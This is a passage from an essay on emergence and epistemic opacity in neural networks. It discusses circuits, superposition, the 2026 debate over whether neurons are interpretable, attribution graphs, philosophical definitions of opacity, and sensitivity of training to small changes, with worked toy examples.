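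Humphreys argues that a classifier seems less emergent once people see how its layers build on one another, and the argument rests on these pictures. It works well against the idea that a new quality appears at each layer for no discernible reason, but less well against Humphreys's own notion of conceptual emergence, which only requires that people need a new representation to understand something. Someone who has seen how a wheel detector combines curves still needs the word "wheel" to understand what the next layer does with the detector's output. A car detector could in principle be written out in terms of pixels, but nobody could follow the result.

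The comparison with the scanner also helps explain Humphreys's worry that the pictures are partly a product of the method. A sinogram taken from enough angles contains all the information in the final picture. But a ReLU unit outputs 0 for every negative sum, so many different patches produce the same output, and no transformation can recover the original patch from it. A picture of what activates a high-layer unit therefore depends partly on the unit and partly on how the method fills in what the network discarded. When a commenter pointed out that some simpler statistical methods can be reversed perfectly, Humphreys replied that those methods are not candidates for emergence and that deep networks are less straightforward.

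### The car detector

The weights between layers provide a check that does not depend on such pictures alone. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying networks as collections of circuits, where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. It focused mainly on InceptionV1, an early image classifier. To find out what a unit responds to, the researchers could use feature visualisation, which Chris Olah had developed earlier with other colleagues. This method keeps the weights fixed and gradually adjusts an image's pixels to increase the unit's output. The researchers then followed the weights down to lower layers and found, for example, that a car detector combined detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels.

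A version with invented numbers shows what such a circuit allows one to work out. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be the outputs of the window, wheel and body detectors, and let

$$\text{car} = \text{ReLU}(1.0\,p + 1.0\,q + 0.5\,r - 1.2)$$

For a clear photograph of a car, the outputs for windows, wheels and body might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. With the body given a weight of 0.5 and a bias of −1.2, the result is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 − 1.2 = 0.8. Without the body, the result is still 0.5. Without the windows the sum is −0.1, and without the wheels it is 0, so the unit outputs 0 in either case. The detector therefore needs both windows and wheels, while the body only raises the output. A real convolutional detector also has separate weights for each position in its patch, so it can respond only when the windows are above the wheels.

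This is an explanation in the same sense as for the XOR network, and it lets us predict how the invented detector would respond to untested pictures. It should respond to buses and fail for a car whose wheels are behind a hedge. In the comments below the blog post, Humphreys says that covering part of an object can make real image networks fail suddenly, though people are very good at recognising partly hidden objects. He suggests that parts of images may not combine as stably as the meanings of words do. In the invented circuit, the failure occurs because windows and a body are not enough to overcome the bias without wheels.

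### How anyone knows that a wheel detector detects wheels

All this assumes that the labels "window" and "wheel" are correct. Räz doubts that existing methods can establish this, and Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, an earlier version of the paper, concludes that "our ability to identify concepts is severely limited". (DNNs are deep neural networks.)

A concept's extension is the collection of things that fall under it, while its meaning includes its relations to other concepts, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Researchers almost always identify a concept in a network through a limited set of examples, and many different meanings fit the same examples. One method, network dissection, compares the regions of pictures that most activate a unit with regions that another program has labelled. David Bau and colleagues used it on networks that classify scenes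 and found units for objects that were not among the labels used to train them. One network apparently learned the concept of an aeroplane in order to recognise airfields and hangars. But the labelling program has a fixed list of concepts, so if the correct one is missing, the best match on the list is still wrong. People who inspect the regions directly aren't limited to that list, but the examples are still ambiguous. Räz points out that the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane.

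Feature visualisation has a similar problem. If researchers adjust the pixels without constraints, the image tends to be unrecognisable, so they add constraints that favour natural-looking images. These constraints could produce part of what people recognise.

A third method, TCAV, lets users choose the concept. They supply pictures that contain it and random pictures that do not, and the method finds the boundary that best separates the layer's activity for the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept, and researchers can measure how closely it aligns with the direction for a class. Been Kim and colleagues, who developed the method, found that colours and shapes were already easy to separate in early layers, while more complex concepts such as gender became easier to separate in later ones. This is fairly good evidence for the usual account, because it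 doesn't depend on pictures of what most activates a unit. But the method only tests for information that a flat boundary can separate, and successful separation does not prove that the network uses that information.

The XOR network provides a small example of the ambiguity that worries Räz. Its first hidden unit gives 1 for exactly the rows of the table in which at least one input is 1. "At least one input is 1" and "the inputs add up to at least 0.5" fit these four rows equally well. They differ for inputs of 0.3 and 0.3, where neither input is 1 but the unit still gives 1. The formula shows that the second description is correct, without the need to try more examples.

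The weights can resolve ambiguities that the examples leave, as long as one already knows what the unit's inputs mean. In the XOR network the inputs are plain numbers, but in InceptionV1 the car detector's inputs are other detectors, which researchers have also named with the help of examples. Any mistake in the lower names therefore carries over to the higher ones. Tracing the circuits all the way down to the pixels would remove the ambiguity, but the explanation would be much longer than "windows, body and wheels". Räz proposes applying several imperfect methods to the same network and trusting the concepts on which they agree. This can fail if all the methods share a weakness, and Räz accepts that agreement would not be final proof.

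Räz's objection casts doubt on whether the short label that makes a high-layer feature understandable also accurately describes when the feature is active. It does not show that the features are absent, and Räz thinks there is evidence that networks learn relations between concepts, such as the relation between aeroplanes and hangars.

### More features than units

A more basic obstacle is that some units do not correspond to a single concept. A well-known unit in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. The leading explanation has been *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by assigning them to overlapping combinations of units.

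Suppose a layer has four units and the network needs six features. It can give each feature its own pair of units:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bird | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A unit in the next layer can detect cat faces by computing $\text{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 - 1)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the outputs of the first two units. The result is 1 for a picture that contains only a cat face and 0 for a picture that contains only one of the other five features. Similar detectors work for the other pairs, so four units can represent six features without error if only one feature is present at a time. But if a picture contains a cat face and a lamp, all four units output 1, and so do all six detectors, including the ones for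 trees and boats. Superposition is therefore useful mainly when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. In a layer with thousands of units, the combinations can overlap much less, so the layer can represent a very large number of features with less interference.

Examining unit 1 by itself is misleading because it responds to cat faces, car fronts and trees, which are unrelated. The weights are just as misleading, since the cat detector has a positive weight on unit 1, which is active for trees, yet does not respond to trees. Following the strongest weights downwards, as Olah and colleagues did for the car detector, would no longer reveal what a higher feature consists of. One would first have to find the six combinations, and nothing in the layer identifies them.

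The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible explanation of it. For example, a layer with two units and two features could represent one feature by the sum of the units and the other by their difference. Both units would respond to both features, even though there are as many units as features.

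Many researchers nevertheless concluded that they would have to untangle networks before studying them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activity using a few entries at a time from a much longer list of features. This raises Humphreys's worry again in a new form, because the features they find are properties of the second network's approximation.

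### The dispute over neurons in 2026

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, helped to establish this view, but in October 2026 he argued that it was mostly mistaken. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, written at the interpretability company Goodfire, reinterprets the examples that had convinced the field. In 2019 he and Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car in that combination so that later neurons could recover it. Superposition does require later neurons that do something like this, just as the six-feature layer would be useless without detectors that read the right pairs. But Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no published second example. He also argues that the neuron that responds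 to cats and cars is responding to a V shape they share, according to a Newsroom America report (2026) on the essay.

Cammarata's experiment with a modified InceptionV1 is stronger evidence than either reinterpretation. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. He kept the size and training data the same but added ordinary architectural improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret. If the original neurons had been confusing because there were too few of them, this change should not have helped, since it added none. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network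 had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

There is less evidence for this claim in language models. Neurons in these models can output positive or negative numbers, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate *pole*. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Some of the difference comes from better tools. One tool marked a neuron for the Titanic as having unrelated jobs because it examined only the preceding text, and so did not detect that the neuron was often active just before the word "boat".

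Some of the difference also comes from what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this extension to related patterns *recursive generalisation*. Someone who had watched the neuron during training would say it has one job with offshoots, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on such choices and warns against relying on a single score.

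A better test is whether a description of a neuron lets someone predict its activity. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model, acting as a judge, used these to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a rather easy test, since a neuron described as responding to Colorado would pass even if it responded only to the state's rivers. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activity that the judge had simulated word by word from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

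They also found that most activations have little effect on the model's loss. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts on each forward pass, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This makes the neurons easier to describe, because a description can ignore most of the weak activations.

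A network may still be hard to understand even if it needs only a small share of its neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026) on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs if its loss may rise by no more than the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in every other family of dense models (those without a router), though in one family it grew by a factor of only 1.4. inneratom-ai also recalculated the figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues had studied, and found that their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 7.8 per cent, if the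 count includes a shared expert that they had left untouched.

Even if all those 286,000 neurons had accurate labels, listing the labels would not be a short explanation of why the model predicted a particular word. This suggests that the percentage of neurons with clear labels is a poor measure of how well anyone understands the model. It does not refute Cammarata's claim about individual neurons, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

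Each position in a text has a vector, known as the residual stream, that passes through all the blocks of a transformer, and each block adds its results to this vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) considered what a neuron adds to the model's calculation as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its current activation.

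They translated such vectors into words using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly a small change in each input of a calculation would affect each output. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to estimate which words a vector in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce.

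One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that adds only one concept at a time can still be useful in many unrelated contexts, as the "John" neuron is, so the figure is not an estimate of how many neurons have more than one function.

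Räz's objection to a fixed list of concepts applies here too, because the lens translates every vector into words from the model's vocabulary, whether or not a word captures what the vector does. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In their second post, neurons chosen for their apparent meaning detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' usefulness would be hard to explain if their apparent meanings were mostly artefacts of the lens.

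Some evidence from image models points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its principal components, which are the directions in which a layer's activity varies most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier for people to understand. This result could be consistent with Cammarata's account, because AlexNet predates the architectural improvements that made his version of InceptionV1 readable. Even then, readable neurons would depend on how engineers design a network, rather than resulting from training alone.

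The two sides may also be right about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the small two-layer network in each transformer block. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, as happened when the cat face and the lamp appeared together. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. This seems plausible, but part of the original difficulty would remain, because neurons in different blocks can influence one another only through the residual stream.

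According to the Newsroom America report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent are less contradictory than they seem, because someone can know what most of the neurons respond to without knowing how they work together to produce the model's behaviour.

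### Tracing one computation in a language model

Researchers try to fill this gap by tracing how units contribute to one particular output. A common estimate of a unit's contribution multiplies its activity $a$ by the slope of the output $y$ with respect to that activity:

$$\text{contribution} \approx a \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

For the invented car detector, this calculation gives 0.9 for the windows, 0.8 for the wheels and 0.3 for the body. An attribution graph extends the calculation over many layers. Its nodes are units or learned features, and its arrows are the contributions between them. The estimates are approximate. Removing the windows lowers the detector's output by 0.8, not 0.9, because the output can't fall below 0. Researchers therefore check a graph by changing the activity of some of its nodes and seeing whether the output changes as the graph implies.

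Such graphs can reveal an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model that correctly names the capital of the state containing Dallas may have stored a direct connection between Dallas and Austin, or it may first identify Texas and then Austin. The answer is the same either way, so it doesn't show which mechanism the model used. If the model does identify Texas first, the graph should contain units for Texas, and replacing their activity with that of units for California should change the answer to Sacramento.

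Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons describe a model's activity just as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, and built a method that traces circuits directly through neurons. Until recently, researchers had assumed that readable graphs of this kind required learned features. The J-lens is another approach to the same problem, which translates the vectors in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that it uncovers reasoning that does not appear in a model's output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved version that discards groups of positions that give poor readings and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps a model uses. They asked readers to treat the result as preliminary.

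Shone and Dunlap found that a model recalls facts through several paths, and that one usually has to change many neurons to make it get a fact wrong. The neurons on these paths generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still interpret them. But someone who finds one path and takes it for the whole explanation would be wrong about what happens when that path fails, because the others may still produce the answer.

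An attribution graph also explains the output for only one input, whereas the formula for the car detector covers every combination of windows, wheels and bodies. A graph for the question about Dallas does not show whether the model uses the same intermediate steps for Chicago, so researchers have to draw more graphs to find out. In doing so, they resemble Bedau's observer, who learns to predict the Game of Life by watching it run.

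### Whether anyone anticipated the features

The general kind of feature a network would learn was often easy to foresee. Someone who knew that a network had to recognise hangars could have guessed that detecting aeroplanes would help. Humphreys adds that it is not very surprising when image networks' features match human concepts, since people chose the labels for the training pictures. He thought a network trained without labels would be more interesting, particularly if its features combined in an orderly way but matched no existing words. Language models learn without such labels, but they are not quite the case he had in mind, because their training text consists of human words.

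Hardly anyone could have predicted from the training procedure that a network would develop a neuron that combines "iy" with "do it yourself", or one used for both a password cracker and a Gospel. Researchers found these features by examining finished networks. They also explained the car detector, in the sense that they could trace in the weights how it arises from simpler features. For most neurons in language models, they can so far only describe, from observation, when the neuron is active and what it adds, without deriving this from the layers below.

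Explanations of this sort can also be wrong for a long time. Olah and Cammarata had every weight of InceptionV1 when they interpreted the circuit with the car and the dogs, and if Cammarata is now right, the field relied on a mistaken reading for six years. Researchers can at least test the correction. If smaller networks have broader categories rather than more arbitrary mixtures, researchers should be able to predict from an image network's size, before training it, roughly how finely its neurons will distinguish one car from another.

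## Epistemic opacity in trained networks and in their training

Researchers can have every weight of a network, as they did with InceptionV1, and still not understand it. Philosophers call this *epistemic opacity*. Paul Humphreys introduced the idea in 2004 for computer simulations, such as climate models. In many simulations, he wrote, "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". Other definitions have followed, and whether emergence makes a network opaque depends partly on the definition.

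### Not knowing the steps

Humphreys (2009) defines two kinds of epistemic opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all. Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and someone trying to know it. A proof that is opaque to a student may become transparent after a few days of study, but a proof with a billion steps will always be opaque to every human being.

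Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model with the "John" neuron, is a useful test because Meta has published all of its roughly eight billion weights. The model uses nearly all of them for each token it produces. Someone who checked one multiplication per second, day and night, would need about 250 years for a single token. If every multiplication is relevant, the forward pass is essentially opaque to people.

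Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys does not say which elements are relevant, and that choosing either large or small ones causes problems. Large elements are few enough for people to know them all, but if the elements are small, it is doubtful that each one matters. The Llama model, for example, has 32 blocks of the same design, and a researcher can easily record what enters and leaves each block. If the blocks were the elements, the model would count as transparent, although hardly anyone would claim to understand it. It would count as opaque if the elements were single multiplications, but partly because of multiplications that barely affect the output.

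The philosophers Durán and Formanek tried to repair the definition by asking whether a person could check the whole process by hand. The Llama model fails this test, but so does much ordinary software. The test also doesn't address what puzzles people about the model, since nobody doubts that the computer multiplied correctly.

In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro keeps Humphreys's definitions but argues that opacity comes in degrees. Some processes are more opaque than others, and the opacity of a single process can differ between people and change over time for the same person. Essential opacity sets a minimum below which a given kind of agent cannot reduce it.

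San Pedro illustrates how people reduce opacity with a pendulum of length $L$, whose angle $\theta$ obeys

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta = 0$$

where $g$ is the strength of gravity. San Pedro treats the computer simulation that solves this equation numerically as an opaque process. For small swings, however, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$. With that substitution, a pendulum released from rest at the angle $\theta_0$ follows a formula that anyone with some mathematics can check:

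$$\theta(t) = \theta_0\cos\left(\sqrt{g/L}\;t\right)$$

San Pedro considers the objection that the opacity has only moved into the expert's decision to make the substitution. The objection is weak here because physicists know how large the error is. The main term they omit is $\theta^3/6$, and for a pendulum that swings 90 degrees to each side, the true period is about 18 per cent longer than the formula gives.

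The Llama model similarly becomes a little less opaque to researchers when they find that one neuron adds "John" in two quite different contexts. But they have no counterpart of $\theta^3/6$ from which to work out how far they can move from the texts they studied before their account fails.

### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency according to what a person knows:

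- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the program's code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

A person can have any of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which calculation they wanted, but they found errors in standard cosmology software only when they ran the same model in two packages and compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment on balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, and nobody could discover this by reading the code.

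The code that runs Llama is fairly short and repeats the same operations in every block, so a competent programmer can see how it works. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can also record the input and every intermediate number. They therefore have most of what Creel calls structural and run transparency, but they lack functional transparency. Creel notes that machine learning involves one algorithm that guides training and another that training produces. Researchers know the training algorithm, but apart from the arithmetic, they mostly do not know the rules by which the trained weights turn a question into an answer.

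Creel also rejects Humphreys's apparent expectation that knowledge of every step adds up to knowledge of the whole. In a small network, someone could follow an image through every neuron, predict the label, and still not know why the network classifies images successfully or how much each neuron contributed.

Researchers can sometimes provide part of the missing knowledge. Creel describes LIME, a method that fits a simple linear formula to a classifier's outputs for cases similar to the one being explained. A doctor can use it to see which symptoms counted towards a diagnosis. Like the pendulum formula, the linear formula holds only within a limited range, in this case for similar patients.

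### Not understanding why

Beisbart thinks definitions of opacity based on knowledge of the steps are too narrow. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. Susan may know that a variable was 0.8 at one step and 1 at the next without grasping that it was 1 *because* it had been 0.8. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone differently.

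Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. By average scientists he means those who have built the system and know its design, but have not yet spent months experimenting with it. Drawing on work by the philosopher Alison Hills, he takes understanding to include the ability to reason about similar cases. Someone who understands an outcome can say how it would change if the causes were slightly different, and which causes would have led to another outcome.

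Anyone who has worked through the XOR network can predict how a change to it would affect its output. If the bias of its second hidden unit changed from −1.5 to −2.5, that unit would never output 1 for any combination of 0s and 1s, and the network would compute "at least one" instead of XOR. With the Llama model, people can often guess how the answer would change if the question were about Luke's Gospel rather than John's, but they guess from what they know about the Gospels. Most of them could not say how the answer would change without the "John" neuron. The model may have other paths to the same fact, and researchers would have to switch the neuron off to find out.

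Beisbart argues that running more simulations to answer such questions takes a lot of computing time and usually yields only rough, qualitative rules. His point about computing time is weaker for networks. A climate simulation may take weeks, but a forward pass often takes less than a second, so researchers can try thousands of variations in an afternoon.

In another respect, the network is harder to understand than a climate simulation. Beisbart distinguishes explanations of a simulation's outcome in terms of the hardware, the computations, and what the simulation represents. People cannot follow the electrons or the billions of computations, but they can know that a simulated sea level rose because the simulated ocean warmed. Climate scientists have this last kind of explanation from the start because they wrote equations about oceans and air, whereas nobody wrote such equations for the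 Llama model. Researchers who label its neurons and trace its circuits are trying to produce that level of description after training.

### Which property of a network makes it opaque

Søgaard (2024) examines what makes neural networks opaque in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a given input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its training data led to its weights and biases. Søgaard considers five properties that other researchers have blamed for opacity and tests each by adding it to a simple model that everyone finds clear. If the model becomes opaque, that property is sufficient to cause opacity.

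The simple models are small decision trees, which are nested if-else rules, and small Naive Bayes classifiers, which combine one probability for each feature of the input. One tree outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders, which is again the exclusive-or function, here applied to "red" and "box". This tree is nonlinear but easy to understand, so nonlinearity alone does not cause opacity.

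| Property | Søgaard's main reason | Inference-opaque? | Training-opaque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (very many parameters) | People cannot keep enough of them in mind | Yes | No |
| Continuity (values that vary smoothly) | Small Naive Bayes models have it and are clear | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Small decision trees have it and are clear | No | No |
| Instrumentality (units with no assigned meaning) | People already use compound quantities, such as mass for volume times density | No | No |
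| Incrementality (training on small batches, one after another) | The result can depend on the order of the batches | No | Yes |

Size alone does not make a model training-opaque. Each number in a huge Naive Bayes classifier is a simple statistic that anyone can count, such as how often a word occurs in favourable reviews. Inference-opacity does not depend on how a network got its weights. A random draw of starting weights could in principle exactly match the weights of a trained network, and the two networks would be equally hard to understand.

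Søgaard considers the objection that the five properties might cause opacity only in combination. He replies that many deep networks lack one or more of them, and that he knows of no small model that is inference-opaque, whatever its other properties. But even if no small model is opaque, size might add much more opacity to a nonlinear model than to a linear one. In a Naive Bayes classifier with a million words, "excellent" pushes every review in the same direction regardless of what else the review contains, so people can know something about the model that holds for all inputs. In the Llama model, the effect of one neuron depends on the activations of others. Søgaard mentions this difference but counts both models as opaque, because his test only classifies models as opaque or not.

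Size is not strictly sufficient for opacity either. A step unit could have a million inputs, each 0 or 1, with a weight of 1 on every input and a bias of −500,000. It would have more than a million parameters, yet we could describe it completely by saying that it gives 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1. If a million equal weights are really just one number, as one could fairly argue, then opacity depends on the length of the shortest adequate description and not on the number of parameters. Nobody knows how short such a description of the Llama model could be.

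The Game of Life is a problem for the claim about small models. Beisbart notes that its states and rule are very simple, but people find it hard to understand how its outcomes arise. Søgaard could answer that the length of a run also counts as size. "Size" would then cover parameters, steps and length of description, and his conclusion would come close to the tautology that people cannot follow what is too long for them to follow.

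### How small differences grow during training

Stein and Raidl use the term *learning opacity* for a lack of understanding of how weights change during training and of the resulting phenomena, such as how fast training converges. They attribute it to three features that training shares with complex natural systems: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and dependence on outside conditions.

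They illustrate sensitivity with the logistic map, a simple model of an animal population:

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the size of the population in generation $n$, as a fraction of some maximum, and $r$ is its growth rate. With $r = 4$, starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 lead to completely different populations within ten generations:

| Generation | Start at 0.51 | Start at 0.52 |
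|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9984 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0064 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.099 |
| 6 | 0.357 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.842 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.996 |

After one generation both populations are close to the maximum, and after two both have almost died out, but one is now four times the size of the other. A biologist who could measure the population only to the nearest hundredth could not usefully forecast the tenth generation.

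For $r = 4$, the exact formula $x_n = \sin^2(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0})$ gives the tenth value directly, without computing the generations before it. Sensitivity to the starting value prevents prediction only when that value is not known exactly.

In training, sensitivity can arise from feedback, because the slope for each weight depends on the other weights. Stein and Raidl compare this with predators and prey, whose numbers limit each other. The smallest possible example has two weights. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies the input by $w_1$ and an output unit multiplies the result by $w_2$, with no biases and no nonlinear function. The only training example has an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$. One step of gradient descent is then

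$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 + \epsilon(1 - w_1w_2)\,w_2$$
$$w_2 \leftarrow w_2 + \epsilon(1 - w_1w_2)\,w_1$$

where both lines use the old values on the right. Adding the two lines shows that the step multiplies the sum $w_1 + w_2$ by $1 + \epsilon(1 - w_1w_2)$. Subtracting them shows that it multiplies the difference by $1 - \epsilon(1 - w_1w_2)$. As long as the product of the weights is below 1 and the learning rate is small, the sum grows without changing sign and the difference shrinks.

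When $w_1$ starts at 0.1 and $w_2$ at almost exactly −0.1, both weights end up near 1 if their initial sum is above 0 by as little as $10^{-10}$, and near −1 if it is below 0 by the same amount. This tiny change at the start reverses the signs of both final weights, but their product is 1 in either case, so the two trained networks compute the same function.

The example also counts against two of the explanations above. Stein and Raidl connect sensitivity with the nonlinear functions in the units, but this network has none, and multiplying one weight by another is enough to produce sensitivity. Søgaard traces training-opacity to the order of the data, but a single training example has no order, and the final weights still depend on the random start.

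### Changing one weight by a single bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured this sensitivity in real networks. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. Then they trained it again with everything identical except one weight in the first layer, which they changed by the smallest amount the computer could store, on the order of $10^{-10}$. After three passes through the data, one network classified about 41 per cent of the test photographs correctly and the other about 31 per cent. By the end of training, both classified about 90 per cent correctly.

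They repeated the experiment with 100 networks, each with a different one-bit change. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 10.6 per cent of the test photographs. When they instead gave each network new random starting weights, pairs disagreed on 10.7 per cent. Rounding differences in a standard software library had about the same effect, so reproducing a particular network would require what Creel calls run transparency.

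Overall accuracy hardly varied. Its standard deviation across the 100 networks was 0.21 percentage points. Anyone who had trained a few of them could predict the accuracy of the next one to within about half a point, but could not predict its answer for many of the difficult photographs. On an easier task, recognising handwritten digits, pairs disagreed on only 0.3 per cent of the images. How much a seed matters therefore depends on whether one asks about a general ability or a particular answer, and on how difficult the task is. (Seeds can also differ in *when* an ability appears, which is a separate matter.)

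The instability also depends on depth. The one-bit change altered no test predictions in a model with no hidden layer, but one hidden layer was enough to produce the instability. This fits the two-weight example, in which one weight multiplies another only because there are two layers.

Later experiments examined when these small changes matter. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both with the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably made the copies diverge, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar early "chaos effect" for changes of about $10^{-7}$.

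Summers and Dinneen, however, had found that the beginning of training was not especially sensitive. Their networks varied nearly as much when randomness began only after 50 of the 500 passes through the data. The results are compatible, because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made one change and removed all other randomness.

Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the copies' weights did not grow exponentially, as it would in a simple chaotic system, so the logistic map is only a loose analogy. Networks that had already been through a long training were orders of magnitude more stable under further training than new ones, although in some language models more of this earlier training reduced stability. The effect of further training on an existing model should therefore usually be easier to predict than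 the result of training one from scratch.

### Starting distributions and training data

Stein and Raidl put more weight on the *initialisation strategy*, the distribution from which engineers draw all the starting values, than on any single value. They cite a study by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio of networks whose units use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function. Two strategies that differed only in the width of the distribution led to test errors up to 12 percentage points apart. One reason is that an S-shaped function is nearly flat for large sums, so the slopes are close to 0 and training barely changes the weights. In another study, by Kaiming He and colleagues, a network learned with one strategy but not with another.

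Stein and Raidl compare the 12 points with the progress on a well-known image benchmark between 2012 and 2017, when the error fell from 16 to 2.3 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a point of error does not mean the same thing on different tasks. They accept that it is debatable whether changing the strategy counts as a small change. Doing so alters nearly every starting weight, whereas Summers and Dinneen altered one bit.

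The case of He and colleagues is also a poor example of opacity, because a short calculation shows which strategy will fail. Suppose each ReLU unit has $n$ inputs and random weights with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. The average square of its sum is then $ns^2$ times the average square of its inputs. On average, the ReLU removes half of this by replacing negative sums with 0. Each layer therefore multiplies the average square of the activity by

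$$\frac{ns^2}{2}$$

The average square stays the same from layer to layer if the variance is $2/n$, but halves at every layer if the variance is $1/n$, falling to about a billionth of its original value after 30 layers. An engineer can use this result to choose a strategy before training. Stein and Raidl say that there are very few principled guidelines for choosing one. This result is such a guideline, and it removed some learning opacity without making training less complex.

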